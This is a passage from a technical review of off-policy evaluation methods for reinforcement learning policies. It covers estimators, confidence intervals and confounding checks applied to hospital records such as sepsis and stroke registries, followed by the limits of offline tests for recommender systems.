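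Gottesman and colleagues prefer policies that actually offer several options, each with a level of confidence, and leave the choice to the doctor. More records would then count toward the estimate, because the policy would allow more of the treatments they contain. However, the estimate would depend on how likely doctors are to pick each option, and nobody knows these probabilities before the system is in use.

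In hospital data, the analyst also has to estimate the behaviour policy, by counting actions in each state or by training a classifier to predict them. Small errors in this estimate compound over successive steps. If doctors choose an action 90% of the time and the classifier estimates 85%, the importance weight after 18 such steps is 2.8 times too large. Weighted importance sampling cancels an error that is the same for every patient, but not one that is larger for the sickest patients.

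Rare actions cause a different problem, because an estimated propensity of 0.0001 gives a one-step weight of up to 10,000. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) limits these weights by modeling the doctors as choosing uniformly at random 5% of the time. With 25 actions, this keeps every propensity at 0.002 or above and every one-step weight at 500 or below. This makes the estimate less variable, but patients who received truly rare treatments count for less than they should.

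An estimated propensity can work better than the true one. In the app example with 1,050 showings, B's observed share was 10.5%, and dividing by 0.105 instead of 0.1 corrects the estimate from 8.4% to 8%. Zhou and colleagues prove that, in large samples of trajectories, ordinary and per-step estimates vary less when the analyst estimates the behaviour policy, and less again when the behaviour model includes earlier states and actions. The extra history increases bias in small samples, and in the marginalised form it also increases the variance. The proof assumes that the model can represent the true behaviour policy, which is plausible for software but doubtful for doctors who act on information they never write down.

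### The policy's own Q-values

A model of future reward avoids multiplying weights, and Q-learning has already produced one. The quickest estimate takes the highest Q-value in each patient's first state and averages over patients:

$$\hat V_{Q}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_a Q(s_{i,0},a)$$

This is closer to a training score than to an evaluation, because it inherits the overestimation that comes from taking the maximum.

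On the stroke records, Rhee compared the policies' own Q-values with estimates from fitted Q evaluation (FQE) across about 450 training runs. The Q-values were 5 to 131 times as large as the FQE estimates, even though the main training method was conservative Q-learning, which is meant to hold values down. The two therefore can't be used interchangeably, but the comparison doesn't prove FQE right, because nobody knows the true values for those patients. Rhee suggests not interpreting a policy's own Q-values alone when they are at least twice the FQE estimate.

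### Fitted Q-evaluation

FQE fits a new Q-function for a policy that no longer changes. It starts with every value at zero. In each round *h*, it fits the new values to the target

$$r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q_{h-1}(s',a')$$

and after the last round it averages the value of the candidate's choice over the patients' first states. The only change from Q-learning is that the candidate's own choice replaces the maximum. That removes the systematic preference for overestimated actions at each update. Each round looks one step further ahead, so ten rounds cover ten decisions.

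A two-step example shows why FQE can use much more of the data. Suppose 100 patients received the candidate policy's first action, after which 80 were stable and 20 unstable. Elsewhere in the records, 95% of stable patients and 70% of unstable ones survived after receiving the candidate's second action. FQE estimates the policy's survival rate as 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70%, or 90%, even if no patient received both actions. If doctors agree with the candidate half the time, half of their individual decisions match the candidate's, even though almost no 18-step trajectory matches throughout.

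Combining patients' records in this way is valid only if the state includes everything that affects what happens next. If patients who are unstable after the first action are sicker than other unstable patients in some unrecorded way, 70% is too high for them. FQE also assumes that its model is flexible enough to represent the true values, and Rhee could not rule out that this assumption was false.

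The records must cover the path that the candidate policy would take. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* points out that they don't need to cover the best possible policy's path, so evaluation can succeed even where the data are too poor for finding a better policy. But FQE gives no warning when coverage is missing. If only four unstable patients had received the second action, and all four lived, the estimate above would rise to 96%. Errors in the records also carry over into the estimate, as they did with the binned insulin data of Frost and colleagues.

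Frost and Harris chose fitted Q evaluation (FQE) for their insulin data because the doctors' behaviour policy is complex and unknown. They also fitted a separate model to estimate the value of the recorded practice. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) explains how to do this by replacing the candidate policy's action in the target with the action the doctors took next. Comparing two FQE estimates is fairer than comparing one with the observed average, because some of the model's error affects both. The comparison is still not perfectly fair, because the records cover the doctors' decisions far better than the candidate's.

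### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation starts from a model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct its errors. For a single decision,

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid s_i)\hat Q(s_i,a)+w_i\big(r_i-\hat Q(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

In the app example, suppose a model predicts a 6% click rate for B. That would mean 60 clicks from the 1,000 showings, but there were 80. The 20 extra clicks, with a weight of 10 each, add 200 / 10,000, or 2 percentage points, bringing the estimate to 8%.

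The estimator is called doubly robust because only one of its two parts has to be right. If the model correctly predicts 8%, there is no error to correct, so wrong weights do no harm. If the model predicts 6% and the log wrongly records B's propensity as 20%, the weight falls to 5 and the correction to 1 point, so the estimate is 7% instead of 8%. In medicine, analysts estimate both parts from the same incomplete state, so both can easily be wrong.

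For a sequence, the calculation works backwards from the last step:

$$\hat V_t=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\big(r_t+\gamma \hat V_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

Here ρ is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities at that one step. The ratios still multiply as the calculation moves backwards, so long trajectories remain a problem. Where no record matches the candidate policy's action, the data cannot correct the model.

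Gottesman and colleagues found that a fitted model can greatly overestimate a learned policy's value. With their rewards and discount factor, and with 21% of patients dying, the doctors' policy was worth about 30. A policy under which everyone survived, after stays of the usual length, would be worth about 50. Their model valued the learned policy at around 70, which would require no deaths and stays about half as long. The weighted doubly robust estimate included some of this overestimate and made the learned policy look better than the doctors' policy. The apparent advantage disappeared on a weighted per-step estimate, which uses no model. Calculating the highest possible value of a policy is quick and would catch errors of this size.

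### How accurate the estimates are

Tang and Wiens compared estimators on a simulated sepsis task with four vital signs and three treatments that are either on or off. They trained 96 policies with different settings, scored them on 10,000 simulated patients, and repeated this ten times. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that an estimator put the policies in exactly the right order.

| Estimator | Rank correlation with true value | What the scores looked like |
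|---|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 | Closest to the true values |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 | Scattered over almost the whole possible range |
| Simulation from a fitted patient model | 0.66 | Nearly all close to zero, and too low |
| Weighted doubly robust, using FQE | 0.64 | Sometimes picked a very poor policy |
| The policy's own Q-values | Below 0.3 | Little relation to the truth |

This 2021 result is a main reason medical researchers favour FQE, and it is convincing evidence against relying on a policy's own Q-values. The doubly robust method's poor performance is also a useful warning. Averaging the scores from FQE and weighted importance sampling selected better policies, as did the two-stage selection that Tang and Wiens suggest, with a shortlist of 24 policies.

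The test was easy, however. The simulated doctors chose treatments at random, which rules out confounding and provides many examples of every action. No measurements were missing, and stays lasted at most 20 steps. Selection generally became slightly worse when the simulated doctors acted almost optimally and varied their treatments less. A high rank correlation also does not show that the estimated values are accurate, because an estimator that overestimated every policy's value by 20 points would still rank the policies perfectly.

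Estimators can disagree widely on real records. In *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU*, Chun (2026) trained policies on 54,551 intensive care stays with hourly decisions. The value of the conservative Q-learning policy was −0.008 under weighted importance sampling and −97.7 under fitted Q evaluation. For the batch-constrained policy, the figures were −0.94 and −107.0. The conservative policy scored higher under both methods, but the confidence intervals overlapped, and Chun concluded that neither ranking was robust.

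The stays averaged about 100 decisions, so each importance weight was the product of about 100 ratios, and the result probably depended mostly on a few patients. The thesis's importance sampling formula averages over whole stays, while its FQE formula averages over recorded states. Chun reports no FQE value for the doctors, saying it is undefined, although the method used in the ventilation study would have produced one. Without that value, readers cannot tell whether −97.7 is better or worse than ordinary care.

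### Confidence intervals

Most analysts build intervals with the *bootstrap*. They draw the same number of patients from the dataset with replacement, recompute the estimate, and repeat this hundreds of times. The spread of the results indicates how much the estimate might vary by chance. Analysts should draw whole trajectories, because the steps within one stay depend on each other. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that drawing individual steps can misstate the error. With FQE, the bootstrap is slow because every repetition requires fitting the model again.

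Wang and colleagues propose a different bootstrap, which uses the records to estimate how each action changes the state, generates new trajectories from those estimates, and applies an FQE-type estimator to each generated dataset. This also works when the data are fragments of trajectories. They tested it on a small grid where a program moves beside a cliff, losing 1 point per move and 50 for a fall. Moves don't always go as intended. The table gives the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true value, and their average width in points.

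| Recorded trajectories | Redrawing whole trajectories | Generating new ones |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93%, width 944 | 72%, width 687 |
| 100 | 99%, width 67 | 86%, width 96 |
| 200 | 94%, width 5.6 | 88%, width 5.6 |
| 500 | 93%, width 3.5 | 95%, width 3.5 |

Each percentage comes from 100 repetitions, so differences of a few points mean little, but 72% is clearly too low. With 50 trajectories, a team has to choose between intervals that are wrong too often and intervals that are too wide to use. Redrawing whole trajectories is the safer choice for small samples on the cliff task. The new method did better on a second task, where the two policies were more alike. With 100 trajectories, its intervals on that task were about a tenth narrower than those from redrawing and about as reliable.

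The grid has only a few dozen squares, and the analyst can observe everything in it. An intensive care dataset with thousands of patients can still resemble the top row of the table if only a few dozen of them contribute to the estimate. Researchers with too few real trajectories sometimes add synthetic ones, and *PERRY* (2025) proposes two ways to build intervals for the combined data. None of these intervals accounts for error from confounding or from a badly chosen state.

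### What a report must state

Zhao asks healthcare studies to report results from several estimators, the effective sample size, uncertainty intervals and simple clinical baselines. Studies should also report the share of decisions that differ from past practice. They should explain how they estimated the behaviour policy, how much they softened the candidate policy and where they capped the weights, because these choices change the estimate.

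Several estimators are necessary because the choice of estimator can decide the result. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) found in *Position* that sepsis studies use different estimators, and different variants of the same one. In their more than 17,000 evaluation runs on a public sepsis dataset, a method's apparent performance could change significantly with the estimator and the problem definition. A team that reports only one estimator could have picked the one that gave the best result. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy* does better by reporting four side by side.

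Disagreement between estimators shows that something is wrong, but they can also agree on a wrong answer. This happens with the useless drug from the audit when the severity column is missing. For a policy of treating nobody, importance sampling gives the same false death rate as before, 16%. FQE predicts the death rate among untreated patients, which is also 16%. Doubly robust estimation starts from 16% and makes no correction. The true rate is 25%, well outside the 95% interval of about 13% to 19%. All three methods make the same mistake because they use the same incomplete records.

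*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tests a system in which a language model trained to imitate doctors proposes treatments and a separate value model picks one. The doubly robust estimate put the policy 0.214 above the doctors on the study's reward scale, with a 95% interval of 0.091 to 0.300, and the estimate from fitted Q evaluation (FQE) was consistent with this. The interval makes chance an unlikely explanation for the difference. But both estimates come from the same hospital records, so a reason for treatment that the records leave out would bias both.

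How often a policy disagrees with the doctors indicates how much of its estimated value rests on unfamiliar actions. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026) plots this rate of disagreement against the FQE value for children on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Unconstrained Q-learning was high on both measures, imitation was low on both, and a policy restricted to familiar actions fell in between. A reader who saw only the values might choose the policy with the weakest evidence behind it. The study also merges the two measures into one score, which is less helpful because a high estimate can then make up for a high rate of disagreement. The ventilation study handles this better by first keeping the 10% of saved policies that best match the data, then picking the one with the highest FQE value.

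Comparing a learned policy with simple baselines shows whether it adds anything. The baselines should include the doctors' own practice, an imitation of it, never treating, and choosing at random, all scored with the same estimators. In *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025), with one weighting of survival against length of stay, the best method scored 0.912 on weighted importance sampling and plain imitation scored 0.904, a very small gain for the added complexity. Luo and colleagues found that random policies sometimes scored higher than learned ones, depending on the estimator and the reward.

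Baselines can also expose a bad measure. Some sepsis papers plot the death rate against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommends. The curve is typically U-shaped, with the fewest deaths where the two doses agree, but Gottesman and colleagues found the same shape for a random policy and for one that never treats. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so the plot appears to support even a policy of giving nothing.

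## Checking whether an estimated gain is real

A policy can score higher than doctors on a sensible estimator, with a confidence interval for the gain that excludes zero, and still be no better than they are. Rhee estimated a gain of this kind in stroke care and then tested whether it was real.

The records cover 44,894 patients treated for ischemic stroke (a blocked artery cutting off blood to part of the brain) at 20 South Korean hospitals after a national guideline changed in 2018. Doctors chose from six options made up of antiplatelet drugs, anticoagulants and statins, once in the acute phase and again at discharge. The standard reward depends mainly on disability after three months, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Rhee divides the score by 6 and reverses the sign, so each point of disability lowers the reward by 0.167. It then subtracts 0.3 for a death and adds 0.1 for a nearly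 full recovery.

Rhee first screened five families of methods on a larger set of patients: conservative, batch-constrained and implicit Q-learning, imitation, and the decision transformer, which treats choosing an action as predicting the next item in a sequence. None beat the doctors. Only conservative Q-learning advanced to the main tests on the later patients. With the standard reward, the FQE estimate for its policy was 0.0069 above the doctors' (p = 0.048). When Rhee added a penalty for early deterioration (a clear worsening within 72 hours), the estimated gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

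Both gains are tiny. Rhee takes one full point of disability as the smallest change that matters to patients, and 0.0101 is 6% of that. The p-values are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from 15 results (five splits of the data under each of three random seeds) that all reuse the same patients. A low p-value here shows that the gain recurs when the data are split differently, but a gain due to confounding would recur too. Rhee also tried 14 rewards. Even if none of the resulting policies were better than the doctors, 14 independent tests would have a 51% chance of giving at least one p-value below 0.05. After correction for 14 tests, only the second gain is still significant.

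### Covariate balance

When a confounder is in the records, an analyst can check whether weighting has dealt with it. In the audit example of a useless drug, 80% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones were severely ill. Dividing by the propensities turns the 400 severe and 100 mild treated patients into 500 of each, and the untreated patients also become 500 of each, so both groups are now half severe. Analysts call this *covariate balance*. They usually measure the gap between the groups in standard deviations, which here falls from 1.2 to 0, and accept anything below a cutoff between 0.1 and 0.25.

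A large remaining gap means that the propensity model is wrong or that there are too few patients to tell. A small gap is reassuring only about the recorded factors. If the records held only the patients' sex, and sex were unrelated to severity or treatment, the treated and untreated groups would balance perfectly on sex, but the treated patients would still be four times as likely to be severely ill.

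#### An easy case: one advertisement at a time

*The Privacy–Utility Trade-Off of Location Tracking in Ad Personalization* (Mosaffa and Rafieian, 2026) applied the check to 10.3 million views of ten advertisements in mobile apps. For each view, an auction picked the advertisement at random, with chances proportional to the advertiser's bid times a quality score. Several factors were out of balance before weighting, most of all the hour of the day, but weighting brought every factor within the study's cutoff of 0.20.

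The success came from the setting, which had one decision at a time, few options and real randomness in each choice. The effective sample size for the best policy was 760,316 out of 3.2 million test views, or 24%, compared with 94 out of 44,894 patients in Rhee's registry. The balance result is weaker than it sounds, because the measure compares averages and the study coded categories such as province as numbers. Two groups can have the same average province number but a different mix of provinces. The random auction is a better reason to trust the estimate.

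#### A hard case: 18 steps of sepsis treatment

In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026) tried the same check on the standard sepsis set-up, which has 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses and up to 18 four-hour steps. At each step they compared patients who had received different sequences of treatment so far. There are 25 possible sequences after one step and 390,625 after four, so most groups soon contain almost no patients.

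For two sequences *a* and *b*, their measure for each recorded factor is

$$\frac{|\hat\mu_a-\hat\mu_b|}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma_a^2/n+\hat\sigma_b^2/n}}$$

where the averages and variances are those of the weighted values. They applied a cutoff of 0.25 and also checked whether weighting made the groups more alike than no weighting did. The measure stayed above the cutoff. On held-out patients, weighting improved balance for the first two steps and made it worse after that. With fluids alone, which leaves five actions, the improvement lasted four steps. Cutting the trajectories short sometimes added one more step.

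Capping and normalising, the usual remedies for extreme weights, make this check misleading. If no propensity exceeds 0.5, every patient's weight after ten steps is at least 1,024, so capping the weights at 100 gives everyone the same weight, which is equivalent to not weighting at all. Normalising has a similar effect once each group has shrunk to a few patients. With either remedy, weighting seemed to improve balance throughout the trajectory, but Spear and colleagues concluded that the improvement at later steps was an artefact.

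They conclude that either the published sepsis studies suffer from confounding or a badly specified model, or the balance measure is too noisy for long sequences. In either case, they argue, nobody can call the studies statistically robust.

There is good evidence that noise at least partly explains why the improvement ended earlier on the test set. When Spear and colleagues cut the training set to the size of the test set, the improvement ended just as early there. The 0.25 cutoff is also too strict for this measure. The measure divides the gap between groups by its standard error, so chance alone would give an average of about 0.8 even between perfectly matched groups. Spear and colleagues acknowledge that the cutoff, which comes from work with a different denominator, may not carry over.

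The result therefore doesn't prove that the sepsis studies are biased. Many of them use FQE, which needs no propensities, so a poor propensity model wouldn't affect their estimates directly. But FQE also needs the state to contain every confounder, and those studies have no balance check to support that assumption beyond the first few steps.

### E-values

Other checks ask how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to produce the whole result. The *E-value* is the smallest association, as a risk ratio, that such a factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome, over and above the recorded factors. For an estimated risk ratio *RR* above 1,

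$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, give the example of low income and later death among 1,461 Americans. The adjusted risk ratio is 1.27, so the E-value is 1.86. The lower end of the confidence interval is 1.03, for which the E-value is only 1.21. A fairly weak unrecorded factor could therefore shift the interval to include no effect.

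An effect estimate can have a high E-value and still be due entirely to confounding. In the audit example, the useless drug seems to raise the death rate from 16% to 34%, which gives a risk ratio of 2.1 and a seemingly reassuring E-value of 3.7. But treated patients were four times as likely to be severely ill, and severely ill patients were four times as likely to die, so severity is strong enough to explain the whole increase. An E-value is useful only alongside a list of factors that might be that strong. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends that researchers name likely confounders, compare the E-value with the associations of measured factors, and report the E-value for the confidence interval as well as the estimate.

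#### Why 18.37 was no protection

Rhee's larger gain came with an E-value of 18.37, and few clinical factors are that strongly associated with both treatment and outcome. Rhee explains that confounding could still account for the gain, because the E-value concerns only factors outside the records. Stroke severity was in the records, and Rhee argues that it distorted the result through the reward.

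There is also a simpler problem with the number. The formula needs a risk ratio, but the gain is a difference in average reward. Rhee converted it with

$$RR = e^{\,\text{gain}/\text{standard error}}$$

which depends on how precise the estimate is as well as how large it is. Counting the three random seeds as the independent units gives 18.37, and counting all 15 results gives 302. More repetitions would raise the E-value further without changing anything about the patients. Rhee reports both figures and describes the conversion as non-standard and probably too high.

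*Intervention–analog association between traditional Chinese medicine syndrome load and lipid/C-reactive protein biomarkers* uses a more common conversion to a risk ratio for continuous outcomes, $e^{0.91d}$, where *d* is the difference in the outcome measured in standard deviations. Disability in the registry has a standard deviation of 1.7 points, or about 0.28 on the reward's scale. A gain of 0.0101 then gives a *d* of about 0.036, a risk ratio of 1.03 and an E-value of roughly 1.2. With this conversion, a very weak confounder could account for the gain, and the E-value would have been a warning.

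### Negative controls

A *negative control* is a comparison in which the true effect must be zero, so any apparent effect is a sign of bias. The control can be an outcome that the treatment cannot affect, or an exposure that cannot affect the outcome. According to *Negative controls and how to use them*, the epidemiologists who popularised the term took the idea from laboratory work, where researchers leave out the key ingredient and check that nothing happens.

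One possible control is the number of hospital admissions a patient had in the year before treatment. Suppose that in the audit example, severely ill patients averaged two earlier admissions and mildly ill patients averaged one. The treated patients would then average 1.8 and the untreated 1.2. The drug cannot have caused admissions that came before it, so the gap of 0.6 reflects the difference between the groups. A team can test a learned policy the same way by using earlier admissions as the reward, leaving them out of the state and running the usual evaluation. Any clear gain over the doctors must be false, because the policy cannot change earlier admissions either.

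Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) point out in *Negative controls* that the test can miss real confounding or signal confounding that isn't there. If severe and mild patients had the same number of earlier admissions, the control would show no gap despite the confounding. If patients who live near a hospital are admitted more often and also get the drug more often, the control would show a gap even if distance had no effect on survival. A study also can't prove that the gap is exactly zero.

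A good negative control has to share the confounders of the real comparison, and judging whether it does takes clinical knowledge. Some researchers also use the control to correct their main estimate. *Negative control exposure studies in the presence of measurement error* advises against this because errors in measuring the treatment or the control distort the correction. It recommends using the control as one piece of evidence among several.

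Analysts can also create an artificial control. In *Tuning LASSO Models for Propensity Score Weighting*, a computer assigns an imaginary treatment, with odds that depend on the recorded factors in the same way as the real treatment's odds. The imaginary treatment affects nobody, so if it still seems to change the outcome after weighting, the weights have left some bias. This is a good test of the propensity model, but it cannot reveal an unrecorded confounder because the computer assigns the treatment using only recorded factors.

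### Baseline prognosis in the reward

How disabled someone is three months after a stroke depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. Rhee trained a model to predict disability from 743 variables known before treatment, and it explained 70% of the variation. Most of the variation in the reward therefore reflects the patient's condition on arrival. If the evaluation doesn't fully separate that from the effect of treatment, a policy can get credit for recommending whatever patients with milder strokes happened to receive. Rhee calls this *reward-embedded confounding*.

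The proposed test replaces the outcome with the difference between the actual and the predicted outcome:

$$r = -\frac{\text{actual disability}-\text{predicted disability}}{6}$$

A patient predicted to score 4 who ends at 3 earns 0.167, and one predicted to score 1 who ends at 1 earns 0. In the audit example, a model given each patient's severity would predict 170 deaths among the treated and 80 among the untreated. These match the actual numbers, so the false gap disappears.

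Rhee applied this to the disability score, to the penalty for early deterioration, and to both. A further test used disability after one year in 35,744 of the patients.

| Reward | Gain over doctors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, three months | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 |
| Standard plus deterioration penalty | +0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 |
| Prognosis removed from disability, no penalty | +0.0033 | −0.001 to 0.008 |
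| Prognosis removed from disability, penalty left as it was | −0.0065 | −0.011 to −0.002 |
| Prognosis removed from disability and penalty | +0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 |
| Disability after one year | +0.0133 | 0.006 to 0.020 |
| Same, prognosis removed | −0.0004 | −0.005 to 0.004 |

Removing prognosis from both the disability score and the penalty reduced the gain from 0.0101 to 0.0025, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.291). Rhee attributes 218.6% of the fall to prognosis in the disability score. The figure exceeds 100% because removing prognosis from that score alone lowered the estimate by 0.0167, to below zero, and removing it from the penalty then raised it by 0.0090.

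#### What the fall in the estimate can establish

The predicted disability depends only on the patient's condition before treatment, which no policy can change, so subtracting it shifts the values of the learned policy and the doctors' policy by the same amount. For a fixed policy, a perfect evaluation would give the same gain with or without the subtraction. In the audit example, an analyst who adjusts correctly for severity finds that the drug has no effect, whether the outcome is deaths or deaths minus predicted deaths.

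The estimate must have moved for some other reason. FQE may have adjusted poorly for severity, which is close to what Rhee has in mind. The prognosis model used 743 features while the policy's state had 421, so the prognosis model may have brought in confounders that the state lacked. By the paper's definitions, the new reward also drops the extra terms for death and near-full recovery. The policy itself also changed. When Rhee changed the reward, the effective sample size rose from 0.21% to 2.5% of the records, which can happen only if the policy or the model of the doctors is different.

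The study gives strong reason to distrust the original gain, since reasonable changes to the reward could remove it or reverse its sign. Its account of the cause is less convincing, because removing prognosis from the penalty should also have made no difference for a fixed policy, yet it changed the estimate by nearly as much as the original gain.

#### Over-adjustment

The test can also hide a real benefit. Suppose the drug in the audit example did work, and cut the death rate by 10 percentage points in both severity groups. Doctors still give it to 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. If a model predicts deaths from severity alone, the risk it learns for severe patients is reduced by the drug, because most of them got it. Comparing actual with predicted deaths then shows a benefit of only 6.4 points, because the predictions already include the other 3.6.

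Rhee estimates that the prognosis model could have absorbed up to 27% of a treatment effect. Tests using artificial outcomes with a known true effect gave 24% to 26%. Correcting for 27% raises the estimate without the penalty from 0.0033 to about 0.0045, still under 3% of a point of disability. However, the 27% estimate and the tests both come from comparing statins with no statins, while the policy chose among six options.

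#### A nearly static problem

The registry is a poor test of sequential decisions. Of the 421 features in the state, 414 were virtually the same at both decision points. Six of the other seven recorded the treatment, and the last was a severity score after 24 hours, which was missing for about 80% of patients. For 73% of patients, the policy recommended the same treatment both times. Rhee acknowledges that a method for a single decision would have done nearly as well.

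There was also little room for improvement, because these were specialist hospitals that mostly followed guidelines. Over 80% of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots, already received anticoagulants. After adjusting disability for prognosis, the study could reliably detect only gains of about 0.006 or more, so a smaller benefit remains possible. The finding does not rule out larger gains in hospitals where treatment varies more.

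### The six-step checklist

Rhee turned this experience into a checklist for clinical studies.

| Step | What to do | Result in the stroke registry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirm the gain with FQE; do not interpret raw Q-values alone if they are at least twice as large | Raw Q-values were 5 to 131 times as large |
| 2 | Use importance sampling only if the effective sample size is at least 10% of the records | 0.21%, so Rhee relied on FQE |
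| 3 | Calculate an E-value, and treat a high one as necessary but not sufficient | 4.70 with the standard reward, 18.37 with the penalty |
| 4 | Remove baseline prognosis from the reward | No significant gain left |
| 5 | Ask the same question with methods other than reinforcement learning | A much smaller effect, and no clear fall in new strokes |
| 6 | Check whether differences between subgroups are stable | Pattern by severity remained; pattern by hospital vanished |

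For step 5, Rhee fitted separate outcome models for patients with and without statins. The estimated benefit was 0.0355 on the reward's scale, and it fell by 75% after prognosis was removed from the outcome. Among the 9,900 patients who could plausibly have been given statins or not, it fell by about 90%. The small remaining benefit was statistically significant. This support is weaker than it looks, because the 0.0355 corresponds to 0.21 points of disability, while another part of the paper, using the same kind of model and the same patients, estimates the uncorrected benefit at 0.006 points.

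Rhee also examined new ischemic strokes, which these drugs are mainly meant to prevent. No treatment comparison showed a significant reduction (p = 0.12 to 0.23). New strokes are a more relevant outcome than general disability, which is a good reason to question the reward. Rhee describes the analyses as independent, but they all use the same registry.

In step 6, removing prognosis from the reward changed the correlation between how much a hospital's doctors agreed with the policy and the policy's estimated gain there from −0.50 to −0.03. The original correlation could have wrongly suggested targeting hospitals where doctors disagreed with the policy more. The estimated effect of treatment still differed between severe and mild strokes by a factor of 4.6, but Rhee offers this difference only as an idea for a trial.

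Rhee applied the checklist to three widely cited papers, including the one on the AI Clinician. None reported FQE or steps 4 to 6, so readers lack evidence they would need, though this doesn't show that the results are wrong. Rhee speculates that gains of 0.10 to 0.32 from raw Q-values might shrink to between 0.001 and 0.003 under FQE. That doesn't apply to these three papers because, by Rhee's account, two used weighted importance sampling and the third matched patients.

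The steps are sensible, and a team can decide on most of them before it sees any results, which makes it harder to stop at the first favourable estimate. I would add a negative control to the list.

 

Nobody has yet tested the checklist on another registry, and Rhee derived it from the same data it appears to explain. A proper test would apply it to policies whose true effects are known from randomised trials and check whether it rejects the useless ones and accepts the good ones.

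## Scoring a recommendation policy from user logs

Academic researchers can rarely run live experiments on a recommendation platform, and the survey *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes offline evaluation as the dominant approach in their field. Their usual test, which is simpler than the estimators for hospital records, measures how well a new system predicts what people did while using the old one.

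### The next-item test

Researchers hide the next item in a user's history and have the system rank the catalogue using only what came before. If someone watched videos A, B, C and then D, the system is given the first three and should rank D near the top. *Recall at 20* is the share of cases in which the hidden item lands in the top 20. *Discounted cumulative gain* (DCG) gives more credit for higher places, usually 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.33 for seventh.

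Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues (2023) argue in *Offline Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation* that this test is unsuitable for recommenders trained by reinforcement learning. They found 24 papers at major conferences between 2017 and 2022 that evaluated such recommenders offline, and 22 used the test.

One objection is that the test rewards imitating the old system, because the hidden item is usually something that system helped the user find. Suppose an app showed someone ten cookery videos and they clicked on one. They would have enjoyed a documentary more, but the app never offered it. A policy that ranks the documentary first and the clicked video 30th gets no credit, while a copy of the old app scores well. Hiding only purchases or highly rated items helps a little, but the test still excludes items the user never saw.

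The test also can't show a long-term benefit. Each prediction starts from what the recorded user did, even if the policy would have recommended something else a step earlier. A policy that varies its recommendations to keep people from getting bored gets no credit for it, because the recorded users never saw those recommendations. Deffayet and colleagues cite experiments by Hojoon Lee's group in which short-sighted programs scored as well as or better than programs trained for long-term reward. Adding a delayed reward, such as how long a buyer kept a product, doesn't solve this, because it measures the lasting value of one item rather than the effect of the whole sequence.

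Finally, a defective agent can pass this test. An agent might wildly overestimate one dull video and rank it first for everyone, but otherwise order the catalogue perfectly. The hidden item would always come second, so recall at 20 would be 100%. But if the app shows one video at a time, every user would get the dull one. Q-learning is prone to such overestimation, and a catalogue of millions of items gives it many chances to occur.

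*On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) compared model rankings on sparse and dense versions of the same data. How well the rankings agreed depended strongly on the dataset and the test settings, so a gap between two models may come as much from the test as from the models. This evidence does not establish how often the next-item test picks the wrong system in practice, which only live results can show.

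### Lists and very large action sets

In theory, off-policy evaluation avoids the shortcomings that Deffayet and colleagues found in the next-item test. It can be straightforward when there are few options. *Stageboost* (2026) describes a system that chooses which short message to show shoppers, such as a count of an item's past purchases. The researchers take the cases in randomised data where the message shown matches the model's choice, and calculate how many of those shoppers bought something. They prefer this to ordinary accuracy scores because a model can classify well and still reduce sales by favouring the weaker messages.

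Matching a new policy's recommendations to logged ones is impractical for lists. There are about 10³⁰ ordered lists of ten from 1,000 items, so the new policy's list will almost never appear in the log. *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) assumes that order doesn't affect the reward and adds up the old policy's probabilities for every order of the same items. Ten items have 3.6 million orders, so ignoring order reduces the possibilities to about 3 × 10²³ sets. Matches will still be too rare unless both policies concentrate on the same few sets, so analysts need stronger assumptions about how people use a list.

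#### Item-by-item weights

An analyst can weight each click separately, according to how much more or less visible the new policy would make that item:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{P(\text{user views the item}\mid\text{new position})}{P(\text{user views the item}\mid\text{old position})}$$

In the audit's example, users looked at the top slot on 90% of visits and clicked the song there on 18%. They looked at the fifth slot on 30% of visits and clicked the song there on 9%. If a new policy swaps the two songs, clicks on the one moving up count three times (27%) and clicks on the one moving down count a third (6%). The estimate for the pair rises from 27 to 33 clicks per 100 visits. Each item must have appeared somewhere in the logs, but the logged lists don't have to match the new policy's lists.

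Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko (2023), in *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric*, prove that DCG, with measured viewing probabilities, is an estimator of this kind and is right on average under five assumptions:

- What a user saw in one session doesn't affect the reward in another.
- The chance of viewing an item depends only on its position.
- An item's reward doesn't depend on the other items in the list.
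- Once someone views an item, only its quality for that user determines whether they click.
- The old system gave some exposure to everything the new one would show.

The first and third assumptions exclude most of the effects that make reinforcement learning attractive for recommendation. The usual DCG formula also assumes that viewing probabilities follow a standard logarithmic curve, instead of using measured ones.

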